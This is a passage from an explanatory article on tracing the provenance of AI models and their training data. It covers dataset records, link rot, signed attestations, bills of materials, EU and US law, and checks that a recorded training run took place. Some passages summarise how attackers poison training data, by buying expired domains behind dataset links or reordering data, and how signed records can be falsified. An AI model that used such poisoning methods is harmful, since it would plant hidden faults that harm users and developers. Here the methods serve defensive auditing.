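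Some of the copies can still be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four of the repositories, all by the same publisher. Using only what the model cards disclosed, they matched one file exactly. With two more details, they matched seven on x86 processors, the usual kind in servers. One detail was the number format of each tensor, which they could read from the published file. The other was a compiler setting that determines whether the processor rounds once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The tiny differences in rounding can change the stored weights.

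Publishers could remove most of the difficulty by choosing the setting that rounds twice. In Liu and Tsai's tests of four quantisation types, this setting produced identical weights on two kinds of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. Publishers would also have to share any calibration file, which the software uses to identify the most important weights. When Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text, 141 of the quantised model's 335 tensors differed.

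To make the signature on WillowMed useful, the stranger would therefore need to sign its files, the hashes of Alder-Clinic and the calibration file, the quantisation settings, and the release and build of the software. Anyone with access to those inputs could then repeat the quantisation and check the result without trusting the stranger.

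## Recording the training data

The model card of Alder-7B lists its training data as "Grove, version 2". An auditor who wants to repeat the training or find out whether the model was trained on a particular document needs a much more detailed record.

### What a dataset's name leaves open

Two developers can use the same files and still train their models on different data. Suppose Grove version 2 contains 1 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) and the developer trains Alder-7B on 1 trillion tokens. The developer thinks books and code are more useful than web pages, so it makes them a larger share of the training tokens than they are of the dataset. Each source's share of the training tokens is its sampling weight.

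| Source | Tokens in Grove | Sampling weight | Tokens used in training | Average number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 800 billion | 60% | 600 billion | 0.75 |
| Code | 150 billion | 25% | 250 billion | 1.67 |
| Books | 50 billion | 15% | 150 billion | 3 |

Training used each book three times on average but left out at least a quarter of the web text. An auditor who finds a web page in Grove therefore can't assume that the model was trained on it.

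Filters are another source of confusion. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) describe in *LAION-5B* how they scored about 50 billion images on how well each matched its text. They dropped English pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26, which removed around 90% of the images. Slightly different thresholds would have produced a different dataset. The developers of Stable Diffusion then trained on subsets of LAION-5B, including one of images that a model had rated as attractive, so "trained on LAION-5B" can refer to several different collections.

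The order of the examples also affects the weights. Attackers can poison a model by manipulating its training so that it later misbehaves. C2PA, an industry group best known for labels that show where photos came from, warns in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that attackers can do this even by tampering with the order of the data.

A record of Alder-7B's data should therefore include the hashes of the files after filtering, the filtering code and its thresholds, the sampling weights, and the order in which documents were used in training. If documents average 1,000 tokens, training uses about a billion of them, counting repeats. Listing them in order by 8-byte document number takes 8 GB, a little over half the size of the model's weights.

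### Datasets made of links

Hashing the files of LAION-5B can't detect changes to its images, because the files link to the images instead of containing them. Each of the 5.85 billion rows gives an ID number, the image's web address, the text, the image's height and width, the match score, and two scores from software that looks for watermarks and sexual content. Anyone training on the dataset has to download the images from their original sites. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) points out that whoever owns an address can remove the image or put a different one there.

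About 10% of LAION-5B's links were dead in 2023, according to *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2023). If that rate holds for the whole dataset, about 585 million images had disappeared roughly a year after the release. Losses from DataComp, a newer family of link datasets, are larger. *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-Training* (2024) reports 1.12 billion valid links out of 1.39 billion, or 81%. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports that a later download had tried 372 million DataComp links by 3 April 2026 and fetched an image from 76.1% of them.

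Only 39.6% of the links in the 2026 download produced a usable image. Most of the additional loss came from a requirement that the shorter side of an image be at least 256 pixels, not from link rot. Some links probably failed because the sites block scripts. The three studies used different links and software, so their results can't be used to calculate a yearly rate of decay.

The images that disappear differ slightly from those that survive. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that the images missing from CommonPool, DataComp's largest collection, were on average larger, contained more faces and matched their captions better. Web archives can't recover most of the missing images, since the Wayback Machine had records for only 21.3% of a sample of 1,000 failed links.

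Some researchers replace the missing images with others. In *Theia*, Giano, Severini and colleagues (2026) wanted 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a collection of links to photos of disasters. Whenever a link failed permanently, their software tried another from the 1.7 million that remained. It also rejected incomplete files and error pages served as images. A team that repeats this in 2028 can also end up with 100,000 intact pictures, but many of them will probably be different. An intact file also may not be the picture that the original annotators labelled.

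Dead links also make it harder to establish what a model was trained on. If LAION-5B lists a photographer's picture but the link was dead when a developer downloaded the data, the developer's model was not trained on it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) notes that link rot makes it impossible to reproduce LAION-5B in full. A developer should therefore record which links it fetched, when it fetched them, and the hash of every image it received.

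### Changed links and poisoned data

Link datasets are also a security risk. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed that an attacker could cheaply gain control of a small share of the images in several popular datasets by registering expired domains and choosing what the old links return. Earlier work had shown that a small share can be enough to plant a fault in a model.

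Signing the dataset doesn't prevent this, because the hash and signature cover only the list of links and remain valid when the images change.

A separate hash for each image reveals whether that image has changed. LAION's software downloaded every image to score it, so it could have hashed each one with little extra computation. The hashes for all 5.85 billion images would take up 187 GB. The height and width recorded in each row are a very weak check, because an attacker can easily supply another image of the same size.

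Hash checks also reject images with harmless changes. Websites often recompress images, resize them or convert them to a newer format, and each of these changes the hash. Suppose a dataset has 1 million links, of which 760,000 still return an image. Of those images, 38,000 have been recompressed and an attacker has replaced 100.

| | Images |
|---|---|
| Links in the dataset | 1,000,000 |
| Links that return an image | 760,000 |
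| Rejected because the site compressed the image again | 38,000 |
| Rejected because an attacker replaced the image | 100 |
| Accepted | 721,900 |

The check stops the attack, but it also discards 380 good images for every malicious one. A developer who mainly cares about security can accept that, but someone trying to reproduce an old model loses another 5% of the surviving images.

A perceptual hash, which software computes from an image's appearance, usually still matches after the image is recompressed. But attackers can design images to match one, so it is better used to choose which rejected images to review than to accept them automatically. Neither kind of hash helps if the attacker controlled the image before the dataset's maker first downloaded it.

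### Keeping the images

A dataset's maker can avoid most of these problems by distributing the images themselves. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) did this in *Public Domain 12M*, a set of 12.4 million images labelled as public domain or released under CC0, a licence that waives copyright. The images came from museums, libraries, Wikimedia Commons and the nature site iNaturalist. Users download them all from one place, so the images stay available even if the original sites change or remove them.

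The team downloaded 38 million images and kept about a third. It spread the downloads over two months to avoid overloading the museums and other hosts. Amazon's cloud division hosts the files through a sponsorship programme, and Meyer and colleagues don't say what the storage would cost without it. Central hosting saves the original sites money because they no longer pay to send the same images to every developer.

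The larger drawback is limited coverage. Meyer and colleagues could host the images because they understood them to be in the public domain, though they don't guarantee that every label is correct. LAION couldn't host billions of web images without running into copyright problems. Public Domain 12M has only 0.2% as many images as LAION-5B, and its content leans towards older and Western material.

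Hosted datasets change too. If a user flags an image, the site hides it until a reviewer has checked it. The reviewer then either restores it or replaces it with a similar one from a reserve of about 25 million. This keeps the dataset's size and general character stable, and each item has its own changelog. But individual images can change, so a citation needs a version and the hash of a manifest.

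### Croissant, field by field

Croissant is the most widely used standard for describing machine learning datasets in a form that software can read. MLCommons, an industry consortium, maintains it and announced version 1.1 in February 2026. The table applies the main fields in MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) to Grove.

| Field | Status | What software can check | What remains a claim |
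|---|---|---|---|
| Name, description, creator, publication date | Required | That somebody filled them in | Whether they are true |
| `license` | Required | Whether it names a known licence | Whether the publisher had the right to grant it |
| `distribution` (the files) | Required | Whether the files are there | Whether the list is complete |
| `version` | Recommended | Whether the number has changed | Whether the number changes whenever the data do |
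| `sha256` | Optional | Whether a downloaded file is the one described | What the file contains and where it came from |
| Provenance | Optional | Whether the linked source records exist | Whether the data really came from those sources |
| `usageInfo` | Optional | Whether a stated purpose is on the permitted list | Whether the user has stated the real purpose |

The hash is the only field that identifies the exact data being described, and MLCommons strongly recommends it for versioned datasets. Software should check the value's length, because several values labelled `sha256` in the specification's examples have 32 or 40 characters instead of 64.

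Version 1.1 recommends PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for describing what a dataset came from, what process produced it and who was responsible. A publisher can attach this information to the whole dataset, a file, a column or a single value. For example, the clinic could name the nurse who wrote each answer in its fine-tuning data. Software can follow the links between records, but the description of each step is still only what the publisher entered.

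Auditors should check for the field `isLiveDataset`, which marks datasets that keep growing. MLCommons advises publishers to omit the hash of any file they expect to update, and to keep the same version number when they only add newer data. If Grove were a live dataset, "version 2" could therefore refer to different text in March and in June. The auditor would need the download date and hashes computed at that time.

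A program can block the use of a dataset tagged as non-commercial in a commercial project, but only if somebody has installed the program and accurately entered the project's details. The MLCommons (2026) announcement therefore overstates Croissant's role in calling it "an active enforcer of data governance".

MLCommons also reports that 700,000 datasets have Croissant metadata. Repositories can generate the basic fields from existing documentation, so this number doesn't show how many publishers have filled in the provenance. Requirements may lead more of them to do so. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine learning conference, now requires researchers who submit a dataset to describe in the Croissant file, in addition to the basic fields, how they created the dataset and what its limitations are.

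### OASIS and C2PA

The standards body OASIS is working on a more business-oriented record. In 2025 it set up a technical committee to develop data provenance standards that the Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, had published the year before. The standards group their fields under source, provenance and use, and include details such as who issued the data, where and how they were collected, where to find evidence of consent, and what the recipient may do with them. A company can automatically reject a dataset with no consent document, but someone has to read the document to judge whether the people in the dataset consented.

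C2PA's guidance focuses on exact files and uses signed manifests, much like those for models. It recommends separate lists for the training, test and evaluation data. An auditor can use these lists to check whether any test files are also in the training data, which would inflate the model's test scores, but the check finds only exact copies.

The guidance also treats training data as an "ingredient" of a model. Alder-Clinic's manifest would have two ingredients, Alder-7B and the clinic's questions and answers, each with an address and a hash. C2PA defers detailed records of data preparation to future guidance. It suggests that signed partitions let people prove statistically that a developer didn't cherry-pick the data. They would need access to the data to do this, because they can't calculate its statistics from hashes alone.

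### Missing and wrong licences

The licence is often the first field an auditor needs, and it is unreliable. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit by lawyers and machine learning researchers of more than 1,800 text datasets on popular hosting sites. Over 70% omitted some licensing information and about half had information that contained errors, according to MIT's *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models*.

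Errors are more dangerous than omissions for anyone who relies on automatic checks. A program can stop at a blank licence field, but it will accept the wrong licence if the name is valid. Requiring this field, as Croissant does, could turn some omissions into errors if uploaders guess.

The auditors reduced the share of datasets with unspecified licences to 30%, MIT Sloan reports. Much of the missing information could therefore be found with enough work, but even a dedicated team could not find the rest.

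*How Do Data Owners Say No?* notes that the usual method of collecting image links for datasets doesn't record the page where each image appeared. An auditor with only the image's address may be unable to find the page that stated the terms of use.

### Sourcelume and full provenance

Apache Sourcelume is meant to carry this information from the datasets to the finished model. It became a top-level project in August 2026, according to *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). It builds on existing dataset descriptions and adds signatures and a public registry.

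In *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026), two of its contributors describe separate records for datasets and models. The model's record refers to each dataset by a stable identifier and gives the number of tokens and the share of the training. In simplified form, Alder-7B's might look like this:

```
Model:       Alder-7B, version 1.0
Disclosure:  complete

Grove 2, web pages    600 billion tokens   60%
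Grove 2, code         250 billion tokens   25%
Grove 2, books        150 billion tokens   15%
```

Software can check that the shares add up to 100% and that a record exists for each dataset, but not whether a list marked "complete" really is. The other options are "partial" and "undisclosed". "Undisclosed" is useful because it distinguishes a developer who refuses to answer from one who forgot.

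Nierbeck and Goodyear say that Sourcelume doesn't decide whether anyone's claims are true. They have tried the dataset records on DFM Mímir, a Danish training corpus, and demonstrate the model records with a sample project that uses a tiny model. A tiny model is the easiest case because its developer can know every source. The developer of a large model could honestly list "web crawl, 600 billion tokens" and call the record complete, even though nobody knows who wrote most of the pages.

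### Committing to a dataset before training

A developer who wants to keep Grove private can still make its later statements about the data checkable. The method is called a commitment and uses a Merkle tree, like those for large files. Suppose Grove has 1 billion documents:

1. The developer adds a random secret value, called a salt, to each document and hashes the result. These hashes are the leaves of the tree.
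2. Before training starts, it publishes the root of the tree in a public log, which fixes the date.
3. A newspaper later asks whether one of its articles was in Grove. The developer finds the article and sends the newspaper the stored text, its salt and 30 hashes from the tree.
4. The newspaper recomputes the path from the article to the root. If the result matches the published root, the article was in the set.

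The 30 hashes reveal no other document. Some of them belong to neighbouring documents, and without salts the newspaper could guess a short text, such as a form letter with a person's name in it, and check whether its hash matches. The proof shows that the article was in the committed set, but not whether the developer trained on that set.

Commercial tools already offer simple commitments. *Training Provenance*, the documentation for a plug-in from the company ar.io, describes how the plug-in signs a short record of a dataset and stores the record on Arweave, a network designed to keep data permanently. The dataset's rows stay private. If the user hasn't supplied a signing key, the plug-in creates one, so an auditor still has to find out whose key it is.

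### Why absence is harder to prove

The newspaper may prefer proof that its article was *not* in Grove. The developer can't supply a path to a document that isn't there, and showing the newspaper all billion documents would defeat the purpose of the commitment.

One solution is to sort the leaves by their hash values. If the article's hash starts with `7c41`, the developer can show two adjacent leaves that start with `7c40` and `7c43`. The article's hash would be between them if it were in the tree. But this works only if the whole tree is sorted, because a dishonest developer could put the article's hash in the wrong place, where the newspaper would never see it. Somebody has to check the order of all the leaves, or the developer has to provide a more complex cryptographic proof.

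The salts also cause a problem here, because the newspaper must know the article's hash to see where it belongs, but it can't compute a hash that includes a secret value. If the developer leaves out the salts, outsiders can again test guesses about private documents. Cryptographers have ways to avoid this tradeoff, but they make the system more complicated.

A proof of absence covers only one exact text. If another site copied the article and changed the headline, the copy has a different hash, so Grove could contain fifty such copies even though the developer has proved that the original is absent. A developer who wants to reassure the newspaper should therefore also let a trusted third party search the dataset for similar passages.

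### Deleting data without losing the record

Auditors want old versions of a dataset to remain available, but the law sometimes requires deleting them. LAION faced this conflict in December 2023, when it withdrew LAION-5B after the Stanford Internet Observatory found child sexual abuse material in it.

In 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It worked with the Observatory and two child protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. LAION compared the dataset with more than 16 million hashes of known illegal images and addresses, and removed 2,236 links without opening the images, as *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) recounts. This matching finds only material already on the lists.

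The new version has about 5.5 billion pairs, roughly 350 million fewer than the original. The 2,236 links account for almost none of that difference, so researchers can't treat Re-LAION-5B as the old dataset minus the illegal links. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had to use a filtered subset of the new version because the original was no longer available. Its sample of 10,000 pairs includes only links that still worked.

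A commitment can preserve part of the record after a deletion. Suppose a patient asks the clinic to delete an answer from its 20,000 questions and answers:

1. The clinic deletes the text and its salt, but keeps the hash in the old tree. Proofs for all the other records continue to work.
2. It publishes a new version of the dataset with a new root.
3. It adds a note with the date, the reason and the number of records it removed.
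4. It leaves Alder-Clinic's record pointing to the old version, because that is the version it used for training.

Without the salt, nobody can test a guess about the deleted text against the hash. Data protection authorities might still object to the hash if anyone can link it to the patient, so the clinic should get legal advice before it puts hashes of personal records on a network that never deletes anything. Deleting the answer doesn't remove its influence from Alder-Clinic's weights.

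Illegal images need more care, because a public list of the removed links would lead people to them. The public note should give only the number of removals and the method. Only organisations legally authorised to handle the list should hold it.

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission published a template for it in July 2025. Providers have to describe the types and approximate amount of data, name the main public datasets, and say whether they used licensed data, user data or the outputs of other models. They also have to explain how they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content. For data they collected from the web, they have to list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, though smaller companies can list fewer.

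Suppose Grove's web pages came from 2 million domains, and the developer lists the top 10%, or 200,000. A local newspaper that isn't on the list learns nothing about its own articles. A national newspaper on the list learns that the developer collected something from its site, but not which articles, or whether a filter later removed them. The template doesn't require hashes or document lists, so neither newspaper can check whether a particular article was used. The Commission chose this level of detail partly to protect trade secrets.

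California also requires summaries of training data. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that such laws leave out the practices, standards and reasoning that shaped the data. For Grove, these would include the reason for weighting books so heavily. A provider can publish more than the law requires. Adding the Merkle root of the training set to the summary would take 64 characters, and the national newspaper could then ask for proof that a particular article was included.

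## Recording the training run and later changes

To see how the developer turned Grove into Alder-7B, an auditor needs a record of the training run and another for each later change to the weights. Even a perfect record of Grove doesn't include this information.

### What the record should contain

The clinic's fine-tuning run is a convenient example because it is small. Suppose the clinic trained on its 20,000 questions and answers three times, in batches of 16.

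| Field | Entry for the clinic's run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset hashes | Hash of the manifest for the questions and answers | Which exact data did the run use? |
| Parent checkpoint | Hash of the manifest for Alder-7B 1.0 | Which weights did it start from? |
| Code commit | Full commit ID of the training code | Which program did the training? |
| Environment | Hash of the container image | Which software libraries did the program use? |
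| Settings | Learning rate 0.00001, three passes, batches of 16 | How long did training last, and how large were its steps? |
| Random seed | 4817 | In what order did the examples come? |
| Hardware | Eight GPUs, with model and driver version | Could the equipment explain a different result? |
| Output hash | Hash of the manifest for Alder-Clinic | Which model does this record describe? |

An auditor can check some fields against each other. Three passes through 20,000 examples in batches of 16 take 3,750 steps (20,000 × 3 ÷ 16). If the training log shows 5,000 steps, the run used more data, more passes or smaller batches than recorded.

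Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a similar list, but would store the settings, seeds and hardware details as hashes. Hashing keeps these details confidential, but an auditor can't read a learning rate from a hash and has to ask the clinic for it. Hashes make more sense for the data. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends referring to datasets by identifier and hash instead of copying them into the record, so the patients' questions can stay inside the clinic.

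If the clinic's engineers later quantise Alder-Clinic to 4 bits, they should write a new record with Alder-Clinic's hash as the input and the quantised copy's hash as the output. They shouldn't edit the old record, which describes a different file.

### Entities, activities and agents

W3C's *PROV-O* (2013), which Croissant recommends for datasets, comes from the main standards body for the web. It describes provenance with three kinds of thing. An entity is an object such as a model or dataset. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened. In simplified form, the clinic's record looks like this:

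```
fine-tuning run    used                Alder-7B
fine-tuning run    used                questions and answers
Alder-Clinic       wasGeneratedBy      fine-tuning run
Alder-Clinic       wasDerivedFrom      Alder-7B
fine-tuning run    wasAssociatedWith   the engineer
the engineer       actedOnBehalfOf     the clinic
```

The `wasDerivedFrom` line is useful for old models, when somebody knows the parent but has no details of the run, though it looks redundant here. The last line records that the clinic also bears responsibility, which matters if the engineer leaves.

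PROV-O can describe the provenance record itself as well as the model. A bundle is a named set of provenance statements that can have its own author and date. Adding or removing a statement creates a new bundle, so an auditor can tell a later correction from the record made during training.

However, anyone can write these six lines about any model. They contain no hashes, and nobody has signed them.

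### An attestation for Alder-Clinic

An in-toto statement names a subject, identified by its hash, and contains a "predicate" with the claim itself. SLSA defines a predicate for how somebody built a piece of software, and the clinic can use it for a training run. In this version the hashes are shortened, and plain names replace the web addresses that identify the formats:

```
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement v1",
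  "subject": [
    {"name": "Alder-Clinic manifest",
     "digest": {"sha256": "52c0...b7e9"}}
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA Provenance v1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "clinic-finetune-v3",
      "externalParameters": {"config": "finetune.yaml", "seed": "4817"},
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        {"name": "Alder-7B 1.0 manifest",
         "digest": {"sha256": "c94e...2a10"}},
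        {"name": "questions and answers manifest",
         "digest": {"sha256": "0be7...f35d"}},
        {"name": "training code and settings",
         "digest": {"gitCommit": "91ad...77c2"}},
        {"name": "container image",
         "digest": {"sha256": "e6f1...08ab"}}
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": {"id": "clinic-training-platform"},
      "metadata": {"startedOn": "2026-09-14T08:02:11Z",
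                   "finishedOn": "2026-09-14T11:40:53Z"},
      "byproducts": [
        {"name": "training log", "digest": {"sha256": "aa38...d914"}}
      ]
    }
  }
}
```

The training platform then signs the whole statement. The settings file is in the same repository as the code, so the commit ID covers both. SLSA recommends keeping them together because it leaves fewer values to check separately.

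According to in-toto's *Statement layer specification*, software matches subjects only by hash, so the attestation still applies if someone renames Alder-Clinic. If a statement gives several hashes for one file, a match on any of them is enough. A verifier should therefore decide in advance to accept only strong hash functions such as SHA-256, because otherwise a file that matched only on SHA-1 would pass.

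Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto can't represent models with several parents, such as merges. This seems too strong, since the `resolvedDependencies` list can hold any number of models. But the format has no standard way to record which models supplied weights and which supplied outputs for a student model to imitate. A developer can add this as an annotation, although other people's software may not be able to interpret it.

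### Walking back to the base model

A hospital that receives Alder-Clinic can follow the attestation backwards:

1. It checks the files against the manifest, hashes the manifest, and finds the attestation with that hash as its subject.
2. It checks the signature, and also that this signer is allowed to sign for this platform. Otherwise anyone with a valid key could name the clinic's platform as the builder.
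3. It compares the parameters with what it expects from the clinic. The clinic's staff set these values, so SLSA treats them as untrusted.
4. It takes Alder-7B's hash from the list of inputs and looks for an attestation with *that* hash as its subject.

In the fourth step, the hospital finds the developer's signed release, which confirms who published the base model. But the developer has published no attestation for the pretraining run, so the hospital can't trace the records further back than Alder-7B. The model card lists Grove version 2 without a hash, so the hospital can't tell which files that refers to.

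The walk also stops at the questions and answers. The hospital has their hash but not the data, so only an auditor with access to the clinic's files can go further. With WillowMed the walk can't begin, because no attestation has its hash as a subject.

A reader can see these gaps but may not notice a missing input. SLSA requires only a "best effort" at listing dependencies, even at its highest build level. If the clinic's training script downloaded another 5,000 examples from the web during the run, the platform might not list them, and the record would still look complete to the hospital.

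### How hard the record is to forge

SLSA's *Build* ranks records by how the build platform produces them. Applied to the clinic, the levels are:

| Level | What happens at the clinic | What a forger needs |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nobody records the run | Nothing, as there is no record to forge |
| L1 | The training software writes a record, perhaps without a signature | A text editor |
| L2 | A hosted platform runs the training, then writes and signs the record | A deliberate attack, which may be easy |
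| L3 | The platform also isolates runs from each other and keeps the signing key away from the training code | A vulnerability that most attackers couldn't exploit |

Level 1 is still worth having because it catches honest mistakes, such as releasing a model trained from the wrong commit.

*AIBoMGen* is stricter than Level 3 in one respect, because its users can't run their own code at all. They submit a model, data and settings, and the platform trains the model in a fixed workflow. Producing the signed record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These jobs were small, and hashing a model the size of Alder-7B would take longer. The restrictions are a bigger drawback than the delay. The prototype supports only classification and regression in one framework, TensorFlow, so the clinic couldn't use it to fine-tune a language model.

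### Why nobody can rebuild a missing record

A software company that forgot to record a build can often create the record later by rebuilding the program and comparing the two files. SLSA accepts these records at Level 2.

The clinic can't do this, because a second training run would probably produce different weights, even with the same random seed.

Recording therefore has to start before training does:

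- **When the data arrive**, the developer notes the source and date. A supplier can change its cleaning procedure without telling anyone.
- **Before the first step**, the platform hashes the data, parent checkpoint and container image, and saves the settings and commit ID.
- **During the run**, it logs every restart and every change. Long runs often crash and resume from a checkpoint, sometimes with new settings.
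- **At the end**, it hashes the weights before anybody copies or converts them.

Experiment trackers such as MLflow and Weights & Biases collect much of this automatically, but their users can usually edit or delete entries. The clinic should therefore export the record and sign it as soon as the run ends.

A developer who recorded none of this at the time can still hash the dataset folder a year later, but the hash shows only what is in the folder now. The developer should date such a record and label it as a reconstruction.

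Some steps, such as many file conversions, always give the same output. Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating these from the rest of the process, so that auditors have to rely on attestations only for the training itself.

### AI bills of materials

An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is a structured inventory of what went into a model. It extends the lists software companies keep of the packages in their products. The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security non-profit OWASP.

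| | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Model | An `AIPackage` | A component of type `machine-learning-model`, with a model card |
| Dataset | A `DatasetPackage`, which a `trainedOn` relationship links to the model | A component of type `data`, which the model card can refer to |
| Parent model | A `descendantOf` relationship | An entry under `ancestors` in the `pedigree` field |

Both formats can therefore record that Alder-Clinic comes from Alder-7B, but neither requires the clinic to do so. SPDX's *AI* profile requires each model to have exactly one "concluded" licence, the one the file's author has decided applies. Fields such as the model's type, limitations and energy use are optional, according to nd-crane's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*. A file can meet these requirements and still be of little use to someone tracing a model's origins.

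Most AIBOMs for public models come from software that reads the model's page after release. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, ran OWASP's generator on 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each and found an average completeness score of 54 out of 100.

| Information in the generated AIBOM | Share of models |
|---|---|
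| Any description | 99.99% |
| A description with real content | 0.22% |
| Licence | 73.14% |
| Training datasets | 39.35% |
| Training settings (hyperparameters) | 25.40% |
| Research paper | 13.50% |

The average score makes the results look better than they are. A fifth of the points are for basic format fields, which every file had, and even the worst file scored 46.6. But the generator probably caused some of the gaps. The intended use was missing from all 97,940 files, although many model cards on Hugging Face have a section on it. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have affected which fields it filled in.

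The study's list of fields also omits the parent model, so the study can't show how often an auditor could trace a model back to its parent.

A generator that runs during training has access to more information. *AIGen* (2026) collects data from MLflow and uses a language model to write some of the fields in SPDX format. In a test on eight small projects, it produced 124 fields, of which 59% were rated perfect and 32% good. The remaining fields, about 11, had substantial gaps or errors, and the language model occasionally made things up. A program should copy hashes and settings directly from the run, and a person should check any text a language model has written before the clinic signs it.

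### Checking records before release or deployment

Tan and colleagues propose a "promotion gate", a program that checks a model's records before an organisation trains with it or deploys it. Besides the training record, the gate reads six kinds of claim about the release:

- the model's name, version and hash
- whether its file format is safe to load
- whether it contains custom code
- the results of security scans
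- a summary of basic tests
- the permissions it needs, such as network access

Tan and colleagues would attach the training claims as signed in-toto attestations and put the release claims in a CycloneDX file. The gate then allows the model, blocks it, or quarantines it for human review, and logs the reasons. At the hospital, Alder-Clinic might pass, while WillowMed would go into quarantine because nobody has signed it.

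The proposal has no results yet. Tan and colleagues plan to test the gate against compromised software packages, malicious models from Hugging Face, and models with hidden backdoors, and to measure delays and false alarms. One planned measure is generous because it counts an attack step as covered if any of the gate's rules reacts to it, even if the gate doesn't block the model. Untested designs are common in this field. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* reviewed 44 studies and found that many proposed a design or prototype but fewer tried one in realistic conditions.

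The number of models in quarantine could be the main practical problem. So few public models have valid signatures that a strict gate would quarantine nearly all of them, and busy staff might start approving exceptions without reviewing them. The hospital could begin by requiring signed records only for models that affect patients.

### What the law requires

Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation covers the model's design, the training methods, the type and origin of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned the data, and the computing power and energy used. The European Commission's AI Office and national authorities can ask to see it. Companies that build the model into their own products are entitled to a shorter set of information about what the model can and can't do.

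Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice promise to keep old versions of their documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market. The EU's AI Act also sets a ten-year period for keeping the technical documentation of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices.

These duties have three gaps that matter for tracing models:

- **Open models are largely exempt.** If Alder-7B's weights are public and its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, the developer doesn't have to write either set of documents unless the model poses a "systemic risk". It still has to publish the summary of its training data.
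- **Small changes don't count.** Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only by using more than a third of the computing power of the original training. At 500 tokens per example, the clinic trained on 30 million tokens, or 0.003% of the trillion used for Alder-7B.
- **Descriptions are enough for most fields.** The Act doesn't ask for dataset hashes, commit IDs or random seeds, so a provider can comply without giving an auditor any way to match the description to particular files.

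Providers whose models were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Some will have to document training runs from years ago using whatever records they kept.

Recent US state laws focus more on safety and security than on training records. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and to release a report with each new frontier model. Illinois passed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. According to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, large frontier developers there will have to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. A developer that hashed its weights at the end of training can use those hashes to check for tampering.

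Nee also mentions disgorgement, in which a regulator makes a company delete models built on data it shouldn't have used. She cites the Federal Trade Commission's 2023 settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. A company can use good training records to work out which models such an order covers. Without them, it may have to delete more than necessary, or may miss some.

### Can a signed record be false?

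A signed training record can still hide problems with the data. The clinic could list its 20,000 questions and answers and leave out 5,000 others that it used but had no right to. An intruder could also poison the data before the platform hashes it, and the platform would then sign an accurate record of a poisoned run. *AIBoMGen* has this weakness too, because it checks a dataset's format but not whether its contents are harmful.

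The usual argument for signing a record is that the signature makes a named party answerable for it. SLSA makes a similar argument for Level 2, saying that it deters people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs.

How well this works depends on the chance of getting caught. Suppose the clinic would have to pay €50,000 to license the 5,000 extra examples, and the fine for a false record is €1 million. If the chance of discovery is 2%, the expected fine is €20,000, so lying is cheaper. Leaving aside the clinic's conscience and reputation, the chance has to exceed 5% before the expected fine is more than the license fee. The stranger behind WillowMed can sign under a throwaway account, so their expected fine is close to zero however often false records are discovered.

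The reply is stronger when the record contains hashes. If the clinic states only that it used "de-identified patient questions", it can give a regulator a cleaned-up dataset, and nobody can show that this isn't the original. Once the clinic has signed the dataset's hash, it has to hand over exactly those files or explain why it can't. But the regulator can't tell from the hash whether the clinic also trained on other data. To find out, the regulator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the clinic's word, such as an independent check of the training itself.

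## Checking that the recorded training took place

In its signed record, the clinic states that it used its code and its questions and answers to turn Alder-7B into Alder-Clinic. A sceptical regulator wants evidence that this happened. The regulator could repeat the whole run and compare the weights, but that would take as much computing power as the original run. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) notes that a government that did this routinely would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The weights also probably wouldn't match exactly, even if the clinic was honest.

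Researchers have developed four other approaches:

| Approach | What the verifier must see | What the verifier must trust | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-running parts of the training | The data, code and checkpoints for those parts | That the developer couldn't predict which parts it would check | 4 billion parameters, though most tests trained only 25 million of them |
| Statistical checks | The data, code and all checkpoints | That a forger can't imitate the patterns of honest training | 4 billion parameters, though most attacks in that test succeeded |
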